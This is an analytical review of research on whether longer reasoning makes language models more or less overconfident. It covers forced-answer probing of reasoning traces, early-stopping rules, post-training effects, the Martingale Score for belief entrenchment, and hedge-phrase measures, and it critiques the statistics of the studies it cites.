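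Missing answers can distort a comparison even when the questions are the same. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked models to estimate population statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, DeepSeek's reasoning model gave no usable reply to 88.8% of the questions because it ran out of tokens before answering. Its median error was 5.9% with this budget and 24.2% with 16,000 tokens, when it answered every question. The lower figure covers only the questions that the model could answer quickly, so the fourfold difference doesn't show that more thinking increased the error.

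### Answers that stay wrong

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini at three reasoning depths. For o3-mini they used OpenAI's low, medium and high settings. They then estimated how many tokens each setting used and gave Claude similar budgets. Both models answered questions from five benchmarks and stated their confidence from 0 to 100.

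On average, deeper reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. On the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8 percentage points from the lowest depth to the highest, and ECE fell by 5.5 points. If the models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence rose by about 5 points, roughly half as much as their accuracy. On the factual questions in SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose more, so confidence grew faster than accuracy.

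The paper nevertheless concludes that reasoning models become more overconfident as they reason more deeply. Part of the evidence comes from questions that a model got wrong at every depth. On these, ECE rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude.

When every answer in a set is wrong, accuracy is zero, so the ECE equals the average confidence. Any rise in confidence then counts as worse calibration, even if greater accuracy on the full set of questions justifies it. For example, a model might answer 100 questions at low depth with 60% confidence and get 60 right, then answer them again at high depth with 80% confidence and get 80 right. It is perfectly calibrated on the 100 questions both times, but if the 20 it gets wrong at high depth were also wrong at low depth, the ECE on those 20 rises from 0.60 to 0.80.

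The selection also removes every question that deeper reasoning fixed. A more informative test would compare the rise in confidence on questions that stayed wrong with the rise on questions that stayed right. If confidence rose more on the wrong ones, it would be becoming less useful for identifying mistakes. The 7-point rise alone can't show whether this happened, but it does mean that a user who receives one of these wrong answers sees a more confident one.

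Mei and colleagues have better evidence, which covers all the answers rather than selecting them by whether they were correct. With deeper reasoning, more answers had a stated confidence between 85% and 100%, and answers in the 90–95% range were correct less often. This suggests worse calibration among the most confident answers. However, the share of usable replies also fell with deeper reasoning, especially on science questions.

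### Guessing how confident experts are

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) reports a larger effect, but on a different kind of task. The researchers used statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose authors label many findings as having low, medium, high or very high confidence. The researchers hid the label and asked the model to guess it.

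They scored the labels from 0 for low to 3 for very high and compared the average guess with the average expert label. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average guess was 6% too high with no thinking and 21.3% too high with a budget of 384 tokens. On a second task, classifying how strong the evidence is that a substance causes cancer, the overestimate rose from 15.6% to 35.6% at 320 tokens.

"Overconfident" here means that the model overestimated how confident the experts were, regardless of how sure it was of its own guess. A model could guess "very high" for a statement the experts labelled "medium" and add that it was only 40% sure of the guess. If about 40% of such guesses were right, the model would be well calibrated about its own answers even though its guesses were biased upwards. The experiment therefore shows that a little thinking made Gemini overstate the strength of scientific evidence, which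 is a different failure from overstating its own chance of being right.

Accuracy also changed less steadily with the thinking budget than the paper's title suggests. On the 300 climate statements, it rose from 41.7% with no thinking to 45.0% with budgets of 64 to 192 tokens, a gain of ten correct answers. It then fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and recovered to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576.

The same model reached 88.3% accuracy with web search, and Lacombe and colleagues conclude from the contrast with these results that access to evidence matters more than longer reasoning. But the IPCC reports print the label in brackets after each statement, so a search could have found the answer rather than only evidence for it.

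### The lock-in model

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, offer an explanation of how longer thinking could cause overconfidence. For a budget of B tokens, they define Acc(B) as the share of correct answers, Conf(B) as the average stated confidence, and the overconfidence gap as

OG(B) = Conf(B) − Acc(B)

They predict that ECE falls as the budget grows towards a critical value B*, then rises. At first, reasoning corrects superficial mistakes. After B*, it mostly adds support for an answer the model has already adopted.

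Their model of this process has three steps. The language model first draws a hypothesis h₀ from the answers it finds plausible. It then writes its reasoning one token at a time, with each token depending on h₀ and the text so far. Finally, it gives an answer and a confidence based on everything it has written. The proof sketch assumes that each new token is at least as likely to support h₀ as the one before, and that stated confidence grows with the share of supporting tokens. Under these assumptions, confidence rises with the budget, but whether the answer is correct depends only on h₀.

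These assumptions don't produce the predicted curve in a model that starts overconfident. If accuracy never changes and confidence only rises, the overconfidence gap can only grow. ECE could fall at first if the model began underconfident, but it would fall because confidence rose, not because the model corrected mistakes. To correct a mistake, the model would have to abandon h₀, which the proof sketch rules out.

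The assumption about later tokens is also doubtful. The probability that a trace will end in its first hypothesis is a resampled answer probability, so it isn't expected to rise or fall as the model writes. Stated confidence could still drift upwards, but that doesn't follow from each token being conditioned on the earlier ones.

Reasoning models do change their answers. *ThinkJev* (Ding, Yang and Liu, 2026) sampled one trace for each of 8,359 multiple-choice questions, cut it at several points and forced an answer at each. With Qwen3.5-27B, 62.7% of the answers were right after 256 tokens and 82.7% after the full trace of up to 4,096 tokens, so at least 20% of the answers must have changed from wrong to right after the first 256 tokens. The lock-in model could still hold if the reasoning model had not yet formed a hypothesis at that point and committed to one later. That may be true of many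 traces, but its defenders would then need to explain when commitment happens and why the earlier reasoning improved the choice.

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), which covers 15,282 traces from 15 models, found that reasoning training consistently increases self-correction and hypothesis testing. Lock-in may therefore describe ordinary models better than reasoning models.

Backtracking can also lead a model away from a correct answer, so longer thinking can do harm even when the model doesn't hold on to its first hypothesis. Zhou, Ling and colleagues read 80 cases in which a larger budget had turned a right answer into a wrong one. In 54 of them, the model explicitly reconsidered the correct answer and rejected it. In one, it had correctly counted 220 arrangements, decided it might have overcounted, and changed the answer to 198.

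How often this happens is unclear. Zhou, Ling and colleagues report that changes from right to wrong outnumber changes from wrong to right beyond about 7,000 tokens. But they also count 142 changes to a right answer and 31 to a wrong one from 1,000 tokens onwards. That would be a net gain of 111 correct answers, which is impossible on a test with 60 problems if they did one deterministic run at each budget, as they describe.

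### Testing the lock-in prediction

Hiremath and Hiremath tested their prediction on Llama-3.1-8B, a model without reasoning training. They wrote 47 questions with tempting wrong answers and set the reasoning budget through the wording of the prompt, which ranged from "answer directly" to an instruction to explore several approaches and check the work. They then asked the model for its confidence between 0 and 1. The implied confidence in the table is the accuracy plus the overconfidence gap.

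| Amount of reasoning | Accuracy | Overconfidence gap | Implied confidence | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 49.3 points | 95.4% | 0.044 |
| Light | 73.2% | 24.9 points | 98.1% | 0.104 |
| Medium | 65.3% | 33.6 points | 98.9% | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 73.9% | 24.5 points | 98.4% | 0.015 |

The reported ECE rises and then falls, the opposite of the predicted curve, and it is lowest with the most reasoning. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge the mismatch but call the results partly consistent with the theory because ECE doesn't change in only one direction.

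The reported ECEs also can't be right if the other columns are, because ECE can never be smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy. With no reasoning, that gap is 49.3 points, so the ECE must be at least 0.493, about eleven times the reported value. If the accuracies and gaps are correct, the model was extremely overconfident at every budget. Calibration was worst with no reasoning and about the same with light and heavy reasoning. Between no reasoning and heavy reasoning, accuracy rose by 28 points and confidence by only 3.

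Even this reading is uncertain, because only 42% of all replies in the study were usable. Hiremath and Hiremath point out that a model may be less likely to give a clear number when it is unsure, which would make the remaining replies look too confident. They tested the larger Llama-3.3-70B only without reasoning.

They also propose an early-stopping rule called CABStop. At regular intervals, it compares the model's stated confidence with an estimate of its accuracy, such as agreement among several continuations, and stops the reasoning when the gap exceeds a tolerance (they suggest 0.10). In their data the average gap was above 0.24 at every budget, so even with perfect accuracy estimates the rule would often stop at the first check. Stopping that early could lose much of the accuracy that reasoning adds.

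### Why the experiments disagree

The two studies disagree partly because they compared different stretches of thinking. Yoon and colleagues, who found that stated confidence became better calibrated along a trace, started from no reasoning. If R1-Distill was overconfident throughout, their TriviaQA figures imply that its average confidence fell by about 8 points. Mei and colleagues compared low, medium and high settings, all of which allow some reasoning. The first stretch of thinking may raise doubts that further thinking removes. Nobody can confirm this from the two experiments alone, because they used different models and questions.

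How long a model should think depends on the task, because a model can work out the answer to a maths problem by thinking but often can't recover a forgotten fact that way. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions without access to outside sources. For most of them, longer thinking did not consistently improve accuracy. Several models gave more wrong answers, mainly because they attempted questions they had declined when thinking for less time. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b thought longer about SimpleQA questions, 95% of its new wrong answers were on questions it had not attempted at lower effort.

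Some of its traces look like lock-in. In one, the model first suggested that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details and became fairly sure of the date, which was wrong. Zhao and colleagues also report that the final wrong answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through the trace at low effort and 17.2% of the way through at high effort. They describe this as appearing earlier, but the high-effort traces were on average more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer probably appeared after about three times as many tokens. The percentages therefore don't show that the model settled on an answer sooner at high effort, although it did spend a larger share of the trace returning to it.

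The difference between recall and reasoning doesn't always hold, though. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared the confidence that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated before and after solving a problem. Calibration often improved, but on logic problems Claude's calibration got worse (ECE rose from 0.341 to 0.472), as did its discrimination (AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695).

Newer models haven't produced a consistent trend either. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on 200 multiple-choice questions at three effort levels. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard, then worsened slightly to 0.121 at high. Some of the improvement may just reflect better answers.

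Hobor and colleagues varied the effort of nine reasoning models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and asked them for ranges that should contain the true value 95% of the time. At every effort level, each model's ranges contained it only 9% to 44% of the time. Models gave wider ranges at higher effort, but the share containing the true value didn't change significantly across the pooled models. *Cross-Lingual Reusability of LLM Pipelines* (2026) also found that GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were persistently overconfident, with an average confidence above 0.91 in their wrong answers.

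The choice of confidence measure can reverse the conclusion. Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025), in *Is That Your Final Answer?*, used budget forcing on 30 competition maths problems and measured the probability of the answer's tokens. As the budget grew to 8,000 tokens, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model became more confident in its correct answers. However, any general rise in confidence looks beneficial when only correct answers are examined, and harmful when only wrong ones are. When Jurayj and colleagues accepted only answers above a high confidence threshold, a larger budget increased the number accepted and sometimes lowered their accuracy.

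Ding and colleagues measured this inflation by cutting the same traces at every budget. At each cut, they used labelled questions outside the test set to find the temperature that made the answer probabilities best fit the outcomes. A higher temperature means the raw probabilities needed more flattening. For Qwen3.5-27B, the temperature rose from 1.61 with no thinking to 4.07 after the full trace. With two possible answers, the first temperature lowers a raw probability of 99% to 95%, and the second lowers it to 76%. The temperature rose in all four models they tested, including the newer Qwen3.8-27B, where it went from 1.68 to 5.31.

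With a separate temperature for each thinking budget, Qwen3.5-27B's ECE stayed between 0.017 and 0.036 while its accuracy rose by about 21 points. Longer thinking thus made the raw answer probabilities more overconfident, but temperature scaling could still correct them. The temperature has to match the budget, because applying the no-thinking temperature to answers given after a full trace would leave many of them at 95% when the better estimate is 76%.

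## Following confidence through the trace

Cutting a trace after every sentence, instead of at a few token budgets, gives enough measurements to plot confidence as a curve. The curve can show when the model reached its answer and whether its confidence rose gradually or suddenly.

### Cutting the trace and asking

1. Let the model answer the question normally, and save the trace and the final answer.
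2. Split the trace into steps, such as sentences or paragraphs.
3. At the end of each step, close the thinking and add the opening words of an answer. Do the same with no trace at all, to get a starting point.
4. Record the forced answer and its probability, or ask the model to rate its confidence.
5. Mark the replies that contain no usable answer.
6. Plot the results against the number of tokens in the prefix, and repeat for many questions.

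The measurement in step 4 depends on the type of question. For multiple-choice questions, *STEP* (2026) adds "Final Answer:" to the prefix, reads the probabilities of the options and renormalises them. For maths problems, *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) ends the thinking, adds a sentence beginning "If I were to give the final answer now", and samples several short replies. The share of correct replies estimates how well the prefix already supports the right answer. When Yoon and colleagues cut traces at every tenth of their length, they also asked for a confidence rating.

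The plot also depends on which answer it tracks. Suppose the model gives 42 a probability of 0.9 when forced to answer early, but eventually answers 57. The curve for its current answer starts at 0.9, while the curve for its final answer starts at 0.1 or lower. The current-answer curve can stay flat even when the model switches answers. The final-answer curve tends to rise whether or not the answer is right, because it tracks the answer the model ended up giving.

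### Where to cut

Researchers usually cut the trace at natural boundaries. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio et al., 2026) cuts at the ends of sentences. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino et al., 2026) splits at blank lines, then merges short paragraphs into steps of roughly 200 to 1,000 characters. It reports that very short steps were too noisy for detecting repetition and that long ones could hide it. Cutting inside a sentence is riskier because it can change the answer. If the trace is cut after "so the total is 4" when the next digit would have been 2, the model may answer 4 instead of 42.

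The shape of the confidence curve depends on how often the trace is cut. If confidence rises by 0.05 in each of a paragraph's ten sentences, the curve climbs steadily when the trace is cut after every sentence, but jumps by 0.5 when it is cut only between paragraphs.

Forced answers also sometimes change briefly and then revert. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* counts these flips when they last at most three steps. On multiple-choice and numeric questions, Qwen3 models averaged about three per trace. The researchers smooth the curve by accepting a new answer only after it has appeared at k steps in a row. This rule doesn't depend on later steps, so it works while the model is still writing, but it registers every genuine change k − 1 steps late.

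### What the inserted text does

A model normally closes its thinking when it has finished, so forcing an answer in the middle of a calculation puts it in a situation it might never reach by itself. Researchers can check for this with little compute by reading the probability the model gives to the closing marker at each cut. If that probability is 0.0001, the forced answer describes behaviour that would almost never occur naturally. Researchers can also repeat the measurement with different wording. In Wang and Zhu's experiments, changing the wording changed the gap between forced answers and free continuations by tens of points. At the end of the trace, the forced answer should match the one the model gave without being forced.

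Some models keep calculating after being prompted to answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) limits each intermediate reply to 16 tokens and excludes replies that continue the reasoning, so that a resumed calculation doesn't count as an answer the model already had. But models may resume calculating most often when they have no answer yet. Excluding those replies would overstate how well models can answer from early prefixes, so the plot should also show the share of replies excluded.

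Reading only the first token of an answer works for option letters but can fail to distinguish numbers, because 120 and 125 may start with the same token. Scalena and colleagues use the probability of the first answer token and discard any trace in which a different forced answer shares its first token with the final answer. They report an average collision rate of 9%.

Even a clean forced answer shows only what answer the model can give at that point in the trace. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* therefore distinguishes between whether an answer is available and whether the model has committed to it. Finding out which answer the reasoning will reach requires resampling the rest of the trace.

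### When the answer settles

Estimates of how early models settle on an answer depend heavily on the definition of settling. Suppose a trace has ten equal steps, and forcing the model to answer after each one gives 7, 12, 9, 12, 9, 9, 12, 12, 12 and 12. The final answer, 12, first appears after step 2, with 80% of the trace remaining, but it doesn't appear for good until after step 7, with 30% remaining.

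Min and colleagues count from the first forced answer that matches the final one. In five reasoning models, 41% to 52% of the reasoning tokens came after that point. They describe the model as already committed by then, but the model in the example would still change its answer four more times. Some early matches are also due to chance. A model guessing independently among four options at each step would first hit its eventual answer at the fourth step on average. The 41–52% range is therefore an upper limit on the share of tokens that come after the answer stops changing.

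*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* instead uses the last change in the model's answer. Qwen3-4B wrote an average of 760 tokens after that point, but its answer changed in only 32% of queries. In the other 68%, the model's final answer matched the one it gave without reasoning, and the researchers' formula counts the whole trace towards the 760-token average. The 32% is an average over several tasks. The answer almost never changed when the model was choosing a software tool, but it changed on about half of the multiple-choice questions.

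Scalena and colleagues looked for the largest one-step rise in confidence, which they call the commitment boundary, in three reasoning models answering maths, logic and science questions. In Gemma-4-26B, the boundary typically came after 13% to 23% of the trace, depending on the benchmark, compared with 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b. Its position depended more on the model than on the task. The rise was also abrupt. In gpt-oss-20b, it was typically 4.6 times the second-largest rise.

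Their selection of traces guaranteed a rise, because they dropped every question that the model answered correctly without reasoning and every trace that raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. But gradual rises could also pass this filter, so it doesn't explain why the rises were abrupt on questions where reasoning helps. The jumps may still be a poor guide to when the outcome became likely. Bogdan and colleagues found that forced answers shift most at sentences that carry out calculations, so many of the jumps may occur where the last necessary calculation appears in the text. The resampled probability could have risen much earlier, when the model chose its method.

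Scalena and colleagues tested whether the text after the boundary matters by changing some numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025 and then forcing a new answer.

| Numbers changed | Answer unchanged: edits before the boundary, later text removed | Answer unchanged: edits after the boundary, full trace kept |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

They conclude that the later text has little or no influence on the answer. But the comparison is uneven, because edits after the boundary leave the earlier working intact, while edits before it leave no working intact. A fairer test would edit the earlier numbers and keep the later text. Changing half the later numbers also altered 28% of the answers, which is a substantial influence.

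### Stopping at a confident or repeated answer

Before the boundary, models are often somewhat confident in answers other than their final one. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on MATH-500, these temporary answers had an average probability of 0.69. Traces with a temporary answer averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for traces that went straight to the final answer.

A program that stops the model as soon as it appears confident can therefore stop on a wrong answer. Min and colleagues applied two common stopping rules to finished traces from five benchmarks. One stops at the first forced answer whose confidence, measured as the geometric mean of its token probabilities, is above 0.95. The other stops when three forced answers in a row agree. The table compares errors at the stopping point with errors after the full trace for the three models with full results in the main comparison.

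| Model | Wrong after the full trace | Wrong at the first confident answer | Wrong at the first three in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42% | 49% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 36% | 52% | 69% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 18% | 39% | 58% |

Across all five models, 44% of the first confident answers and 64% of the first repeated ones were wrong. If the models had continued reasoning, they would have corrected 42% of the wrong confident answers and 55% of the wrong repeated ones. These averages imply that stopping at the first confident answer would have produced a wrong final answer instead of a correct one roughly one time in five, and stopping at the first repeated answer roughly one time in three.

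Repeated answers from neighbouring prefixes are weak evidence because those prefixes share almost all their text. A model that hasn't reached the useful part of its reasoning can give the same wrong answer several times, which makes the curve look settled.

A late rise in confidence can also mislead. Welch and colleagues found that when a trace about an image mentioned the predicted answer more often, the model tended to give that answer a higher final probability, even when the answer was wrong.

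### How correct and incorrect traces differ

Plotting the model's uncertainty about each next token gives another curve, without forcing the model to answer. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* summarises such curves by their average level in the early, middle and late parts of the trace, their slope, and how closely they follow a straight line. The researchers also measured uncertainty about the eventual answer at each point. Using traces from five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, they trained classifiers on these features to predict whether a trace would reach the correct answer.

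The best AUROC was 0.807, for an ordinary 0.5-billion-parameter model on the word problems in GSM8K. The two reasoning models reached 0.786 and 0.727 on the same benchmark, but only 0.672 and 0.657 on a set of logic problems. The first 300 tokens alone gave an AUROC of up to 0.801. An ordinary model can solve a whole GSM8K problem in a few hundred tokens, so 300 tokens may not be as early in its response as it would be for a reasoning model.

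Incorrect traces were more uncertain throughout on most measures, and their uncertainty usually fell less steeply. However, the paper's abstract describes the decline in correct traces as steeper and less linear, while its discussion describes the decline in incorrect traces as steeper and more linear. Differences between models explain part of this inconsistency. The decline was more linear for correct traces in Llama 3.1, but for incorrect traces in the reasoning models. Neither pattern would be safe to use on a new model without testing it first.

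In one example, Qwen3 was asked how much more likely one result of rolling a die was than another. For two versions of the question, it calculated probabilities of 50% and 25% and considered whether to give the difference or the ratio. It gave the difference in one trace, which was the expected answer of 25%, but gave the ratio in the other and answered 200%. When it chose the ratio, its uncertainty reached about 2.4 times the average of the surrounding 200 tokens. However, the largest peaks in both traces came at the very beginning and at the heading for the final answer, so looking for the highest peak would have missed the mistake.

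*How Language Models Fail* tests how much of the trace a program needs to detect a failure. The researchers took averages and maximums of several token-uncertainty measures over early windows, from the first 128 tokens to the first 2,048, and then over the whole trace. They trained a classifier on each version and measured its performance by the area under the precision–recall curve (PR-AUC), which rewards finding failures without many false alarms. They labelled failures "committed" if an early window worked better than the whole trace, meaning the model had taken a wrong path early, and "persistent" if the whole trace worked best, meaning the model stayed uncertain throughout.

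Of the 23 combinations of model and benchmark, 14 were committed and 9 were persistent. This count includes one benchmark that was split by difficulty for one model. Nine of the committed combinations were in mathematics, but mathematics also made up 13 of the 23 tested. Each label describes a whole combination, so a combination labelled committed can still contain traces in which confidence fluctuated to the end.

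The evidence for two separate processes is weak. In most of the committed combinations, the 95% interval for the early window's advantage included zero, and the pooled advantage was only 0.013 in PR-AUC. The researchers also cite the positive advantage in all 14 committed combinations as support, but they labeled a combination committed only if its advantage was positive. Choosing the best of several windows inflates the advantage further.

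Another, simpler explanation for why more text can make detection worse is that the features are averages and maximums over the window, so a longer window dilutes whatever happened early, even if the model hasn't committed to anything. Giving the classifier the early and later features separately would show whether the later text adds anything.

### Post-training and the usefulness of confidence

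The training method may determine which part of the trace carries useful information. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same maths problems. Supervised fine-tuning taught one version to imitate correct traces from a stronger model. Reinforcement learning rewarded another for correct answers. The third, trained by on-policy distillation, wrote its own traces and learned to match the stronger model's token probabilities on them.

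Their measure is DeepConf's token confidence, not the probability of an answer. They tested it at three stages:

- **Before reasoning.** They used the confidence at the end of the prompt to predict whether a majority vote would solve the problem.
- **During reasoning.** They stopped traces whose confidence, averaged over a sliding window, fell below a threshold.
- **After reasoning.** They kept the most confident 10% of the traces and took a majority vote among them.

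The table gives averages over four maths benchmarks for the first and last stages. For the middle stage, it gives accuracy on AIME 2024 with the full token budget and with 30% of it.

| Training | Before: AUROC | During: accuracy | After: vote of all traces → top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 18.8% → 26.9% | 59.8% → 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 21.6% → 22.9% | 57.4% → 62.8% |
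| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 20.8% → 26.5% | 58.5% → 53.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that distillation gives the best confidence before reasoning, fine-tuning during it, and reinforcement learning after it. The averages support the last conclusion most clearly, because filtering by confidence raised average accuracy for the reinforcement-trained model and lowered it for the other two. But more than half of that model's average gain came from AIME 2025, where its accuracy rose from 29.3% to 40.7%, a gain of between three and four problems out of 30.

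The result before reasoning is harder to interpret. The reinforcement-trained model's AUROC of 0.320 is worse than chance because the model tended to be less confident about its first token on problems it went on to solve than on those it didn't. Reversing the score would give 0.680, better than the distilled model's 0.644, so reinforcement learning evidently hadn't erased the information. However, someone would have to know in advance that the score needs reversing. The fine-tuned model's advantage during reasoning also depends on the benchmark. On MATH-500, cutting the budget to 30% raised the distilled model's accuracy by 6.6 points and the fine-tuned model's by 4.6.

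The three models' confidence curves on AIME 2024 had different shapes. In the fine-tuned model, confidence was higher in correct traces than in incorrect ones for most of their length. In the reinforcement-trained model, confidence was nearly the same in both groups at first and then diverged. In the distilled model, confidence started higher in correct traces but later became higher in incorrect ones. Averaging over the whole trace would therefore mix a part where confidence is a useful signal of correctness with a part where it is misleading.

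Li and colleagues therefore tried using only the useful part of each trace. With the last 40%, the reinforcement-trained model reached 63.5% accuracy in a vote among its most confident 5% of traces. With the first 60%, accuracy in a vote among the distilled model's most confident 10% of traces rose from 53.5% to 55.0%, still below the 58.5% it got without filtering.

They chose these intervals from the AIME 2024 curves, so the results on that benchmark aren't an independent test. A program can't apply the intervals exactly while a model is still writing, because the final length is unknown. The curves also mix problems of different difficulty, which Mallappa avoided by comparing traces within the same problem. The study used a single 7-billion-parameter starting model and only maths problems, so it can't show that the three training methods produce these shapes in general.

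### The Martingale Score

Many questions have no answer key, so researchers can't sort the traces into correct and incorrect. He and colleagues propose a score that needs only the beliefs expressed along the way. If a reasoner updates soundly, its current belief shouldn't predict the direction of its next change. They test this with a regression over many questions:

Δb = β₀ + β₁ × b_prior + ε

Here b_prior is the probability of "yes" before a reasoning step, Δb is the change in that probability during the step, and ε is the part of the change that the line doesn't explain. The Martingale Score is the estimated slope β₁. The martingale property predicts a score of zero. A positive score means high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

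The study used forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, disputed opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and questions about whether a machine-learning conference accepted a paper. Six models reasoned step by step under three conditions: with a system prompt that encouraged critical thinking, with one that told the model to argue only for its existing belief, and with no system prompt.

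The score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations, and significantly so in 48. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for disputed opinions. These are scores per reasoning step, so small values can add up. If a slope of 0.037 applied at each of ten steps, two questions that started at 0.2 and 0.8 would end about 0.86 apart. Having two copies of a model debate each other reduced the effect, and none of the scores for debates about forecasts differed significantly from zero.

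DeepSeek-R1 was significantly less prone to entrenchment than the other five models. It was also the only one trained specifically to reason, and He and colleagues say they haven't studied such models systematically.

The prompt for one-sided arguments is a check on the score, which should rise when a model follows that prompt. On forecasts, the score was higher than with no system prompt in five of the six models. On paper decisions, however, three models had negative scores under this prompt, two of them significantly negative. The score can therefore fail to detect one-sided reasoning even when the researchers have asked for it.

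He and colleagues also compared the absolute value of the Martingale Score with the Brier score. In forecasting, combinations with larger Martingale Scores had worse Brier scores. On the fitted line for step-by-step reasoning, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score just under 0.25, the result of always saying 50%. A Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to a Brier score worse than 0.25. They acknowledge that they didn't demonstrate the link for paper decisions, and suggest this is because acceptance decisions are noisy. A correlation between combinations doesn't prove that entrenchment caused the poor forecasts, although they describe the relationship as causal.

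One objection is that the beliefs came from GPT-4o, which read the reasoning and assigned a probability to every step, rather than from the models that wrote it. The instructions asked GPT-4o for its own assessment as an independent observer, so the numbers measure how far the text moved GPT-4o's probabilities. If the text repeats one side of an argument and GPT-4o's probability moves a little further toward that side each time, the score will be positive whatever happened to the reasoning model's own probabilities. GPT-4o also received all the steps at once, so later steps could have influenced its ratings of earlier ones.

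He and colleagues reply that judge bias is highly unlikely to explain the results because other judges agree with GPT-4o. Its ratings correlated at 0.75 to 0.78 with those of three other models, and at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two people, who rated 20 and 18 problems. This agreement shows that different readers get similar impressions from the same text, but they could still share a tendency to drift as they read. Random errors in the ratings are less of a concern. An accidentally high rating tends to be followed by a lower one, which pushes the slope down, so independent noise would hide entrenchment rather than create it.

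The other objection is that a sound reasoner can get a positive score. The martingale property concerns the changes a reasoner expects given its own beliefs, but the regression uses the changes that actually happen across many questions, and these can differ if the starting beliefs are miscalibrated. Suppose a reasoner starts at 0.7 on questions where "yes" is right 90% of the time, and at 0.3 on questions where it is right 10% of the time. It then finds conclusive evidence on each question and correctly moves to 1 or 0. The average change is +0.2 in the first group and −0.2 in the second, which gives a slope of 0.4 / 0.4 = 1. This score is very high, even though the reasoner's only mistake was starting too cautiously. A reasoner that started at 0.9 and 0.1, with true frequencies of 70% and 30%, and updated the same way would score −0.5.

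He and colleagues don't discuss this case, but their Brier results partly address it. The cautious reasoner's updates greatly improve its accuracy, whereas in their forecasting data larger scores went with worse accuracy. But they also found that beliefs moved slightly closer to the truth on average, as would happen if the models had started out too cautious. Comparing the calibration of the first and last beliefs on resolved forecasts would help separate the explanations. If the last beliefs match the observed frequencies better, at least some of the predictable change was a correction.

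## Comparing the hedges in the trace with measured confidence

The Martingale Score used a second model to turn text into beliefs. Comparing a trace's hedges with a measured confidence requires a similar step to convert the hedges into numbers.

### Counting hedges and scoring sentences

The simplest method is to count phrases from a list. Yang and colleagues search for "wait", "hmm", "actually", "let me recheck", "I made a mistake" and similar phrases. A fixed list is easy to reproduce, but it misses other phrases a particular model uses to express doubt.

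In *SELFDOUBT*, Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026) build two lists of phrases for each model, one for uncertainty and one for checking. They first ask several language models for words that signal each, and keep the words most of the models agree on. They then collect 90 traces from the model under study and extract every phrase of up to three words that occurs in at least nine of them. An embedding model, which represents text as vectors, measures whether each phrase is closer in meaning to the uncertainty words or the checking words, and phrases clearly closer to one group join its list. The method doesn't require knowing which answers were right, but the researchers choose the cut-offs for each model by inspecting the phrases.

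Yang and colleagues count "let me recheck" as a hesitation, while Pandey and colleagues count "let me check" as verification, which offsets a hedge. A trace with a lot of checking would therefore score as doubtful by the first method and reassuring by the second, so a hedge count is hard to interpret without the list of phrases used to produce it.

A language model can also rate how sure each passage sounds. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) splits traces into steps at blank lines and uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to give each step a decisiveness score from 0 to 1. In the prompt's scored examples, a sentence with "probably" gets 0.689, one that calls the odds about even gets 0.506, and "The answer is 100" gets 1. The judge model's scores had a correlation with people's ratings of 0.88 on short sentences with hedges and 0.63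 on longer passages, which are more like reasoning steps.

Some of the example scores reflect how probable a sentence makes an event rather than how sure the sentence sounds. One example states that there is little chance that anyone other than a named man directed a film. This is a confident claim about him, but it scores 0.129, roughly the probability people attach to "little chance". If a reasoning model dismisses an option as "highly unlikely", its trace might get a low score for the same reason. Another example consists of two questions to the reader and scores 0.011. A trace with many self-directed questions could therefore score low even if the model isn't in doubt.

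### What "likely" and "possible" mean to models and people

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to assign a probability from 0 to 100 to each of eleven expressions, and compared the replies with averages compiled from 20 studies of people. On average, the models put the expressions in the same order as people, and their values for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" were close to 0, 50 and 100. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people. People also disagree with each other about this word, with some placing it near 0 and others near 50.

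The models gave somewhat higher numbers than people to most of the other expressions. If "likely" and "unlikely" were exact opposites, their values would add up to 100. People's averages add up to 85, and the models' add up to about 96. Someone who reads "unlikely" in a model's output will therefore tend to assume a lower probability than the model assigns to the word.

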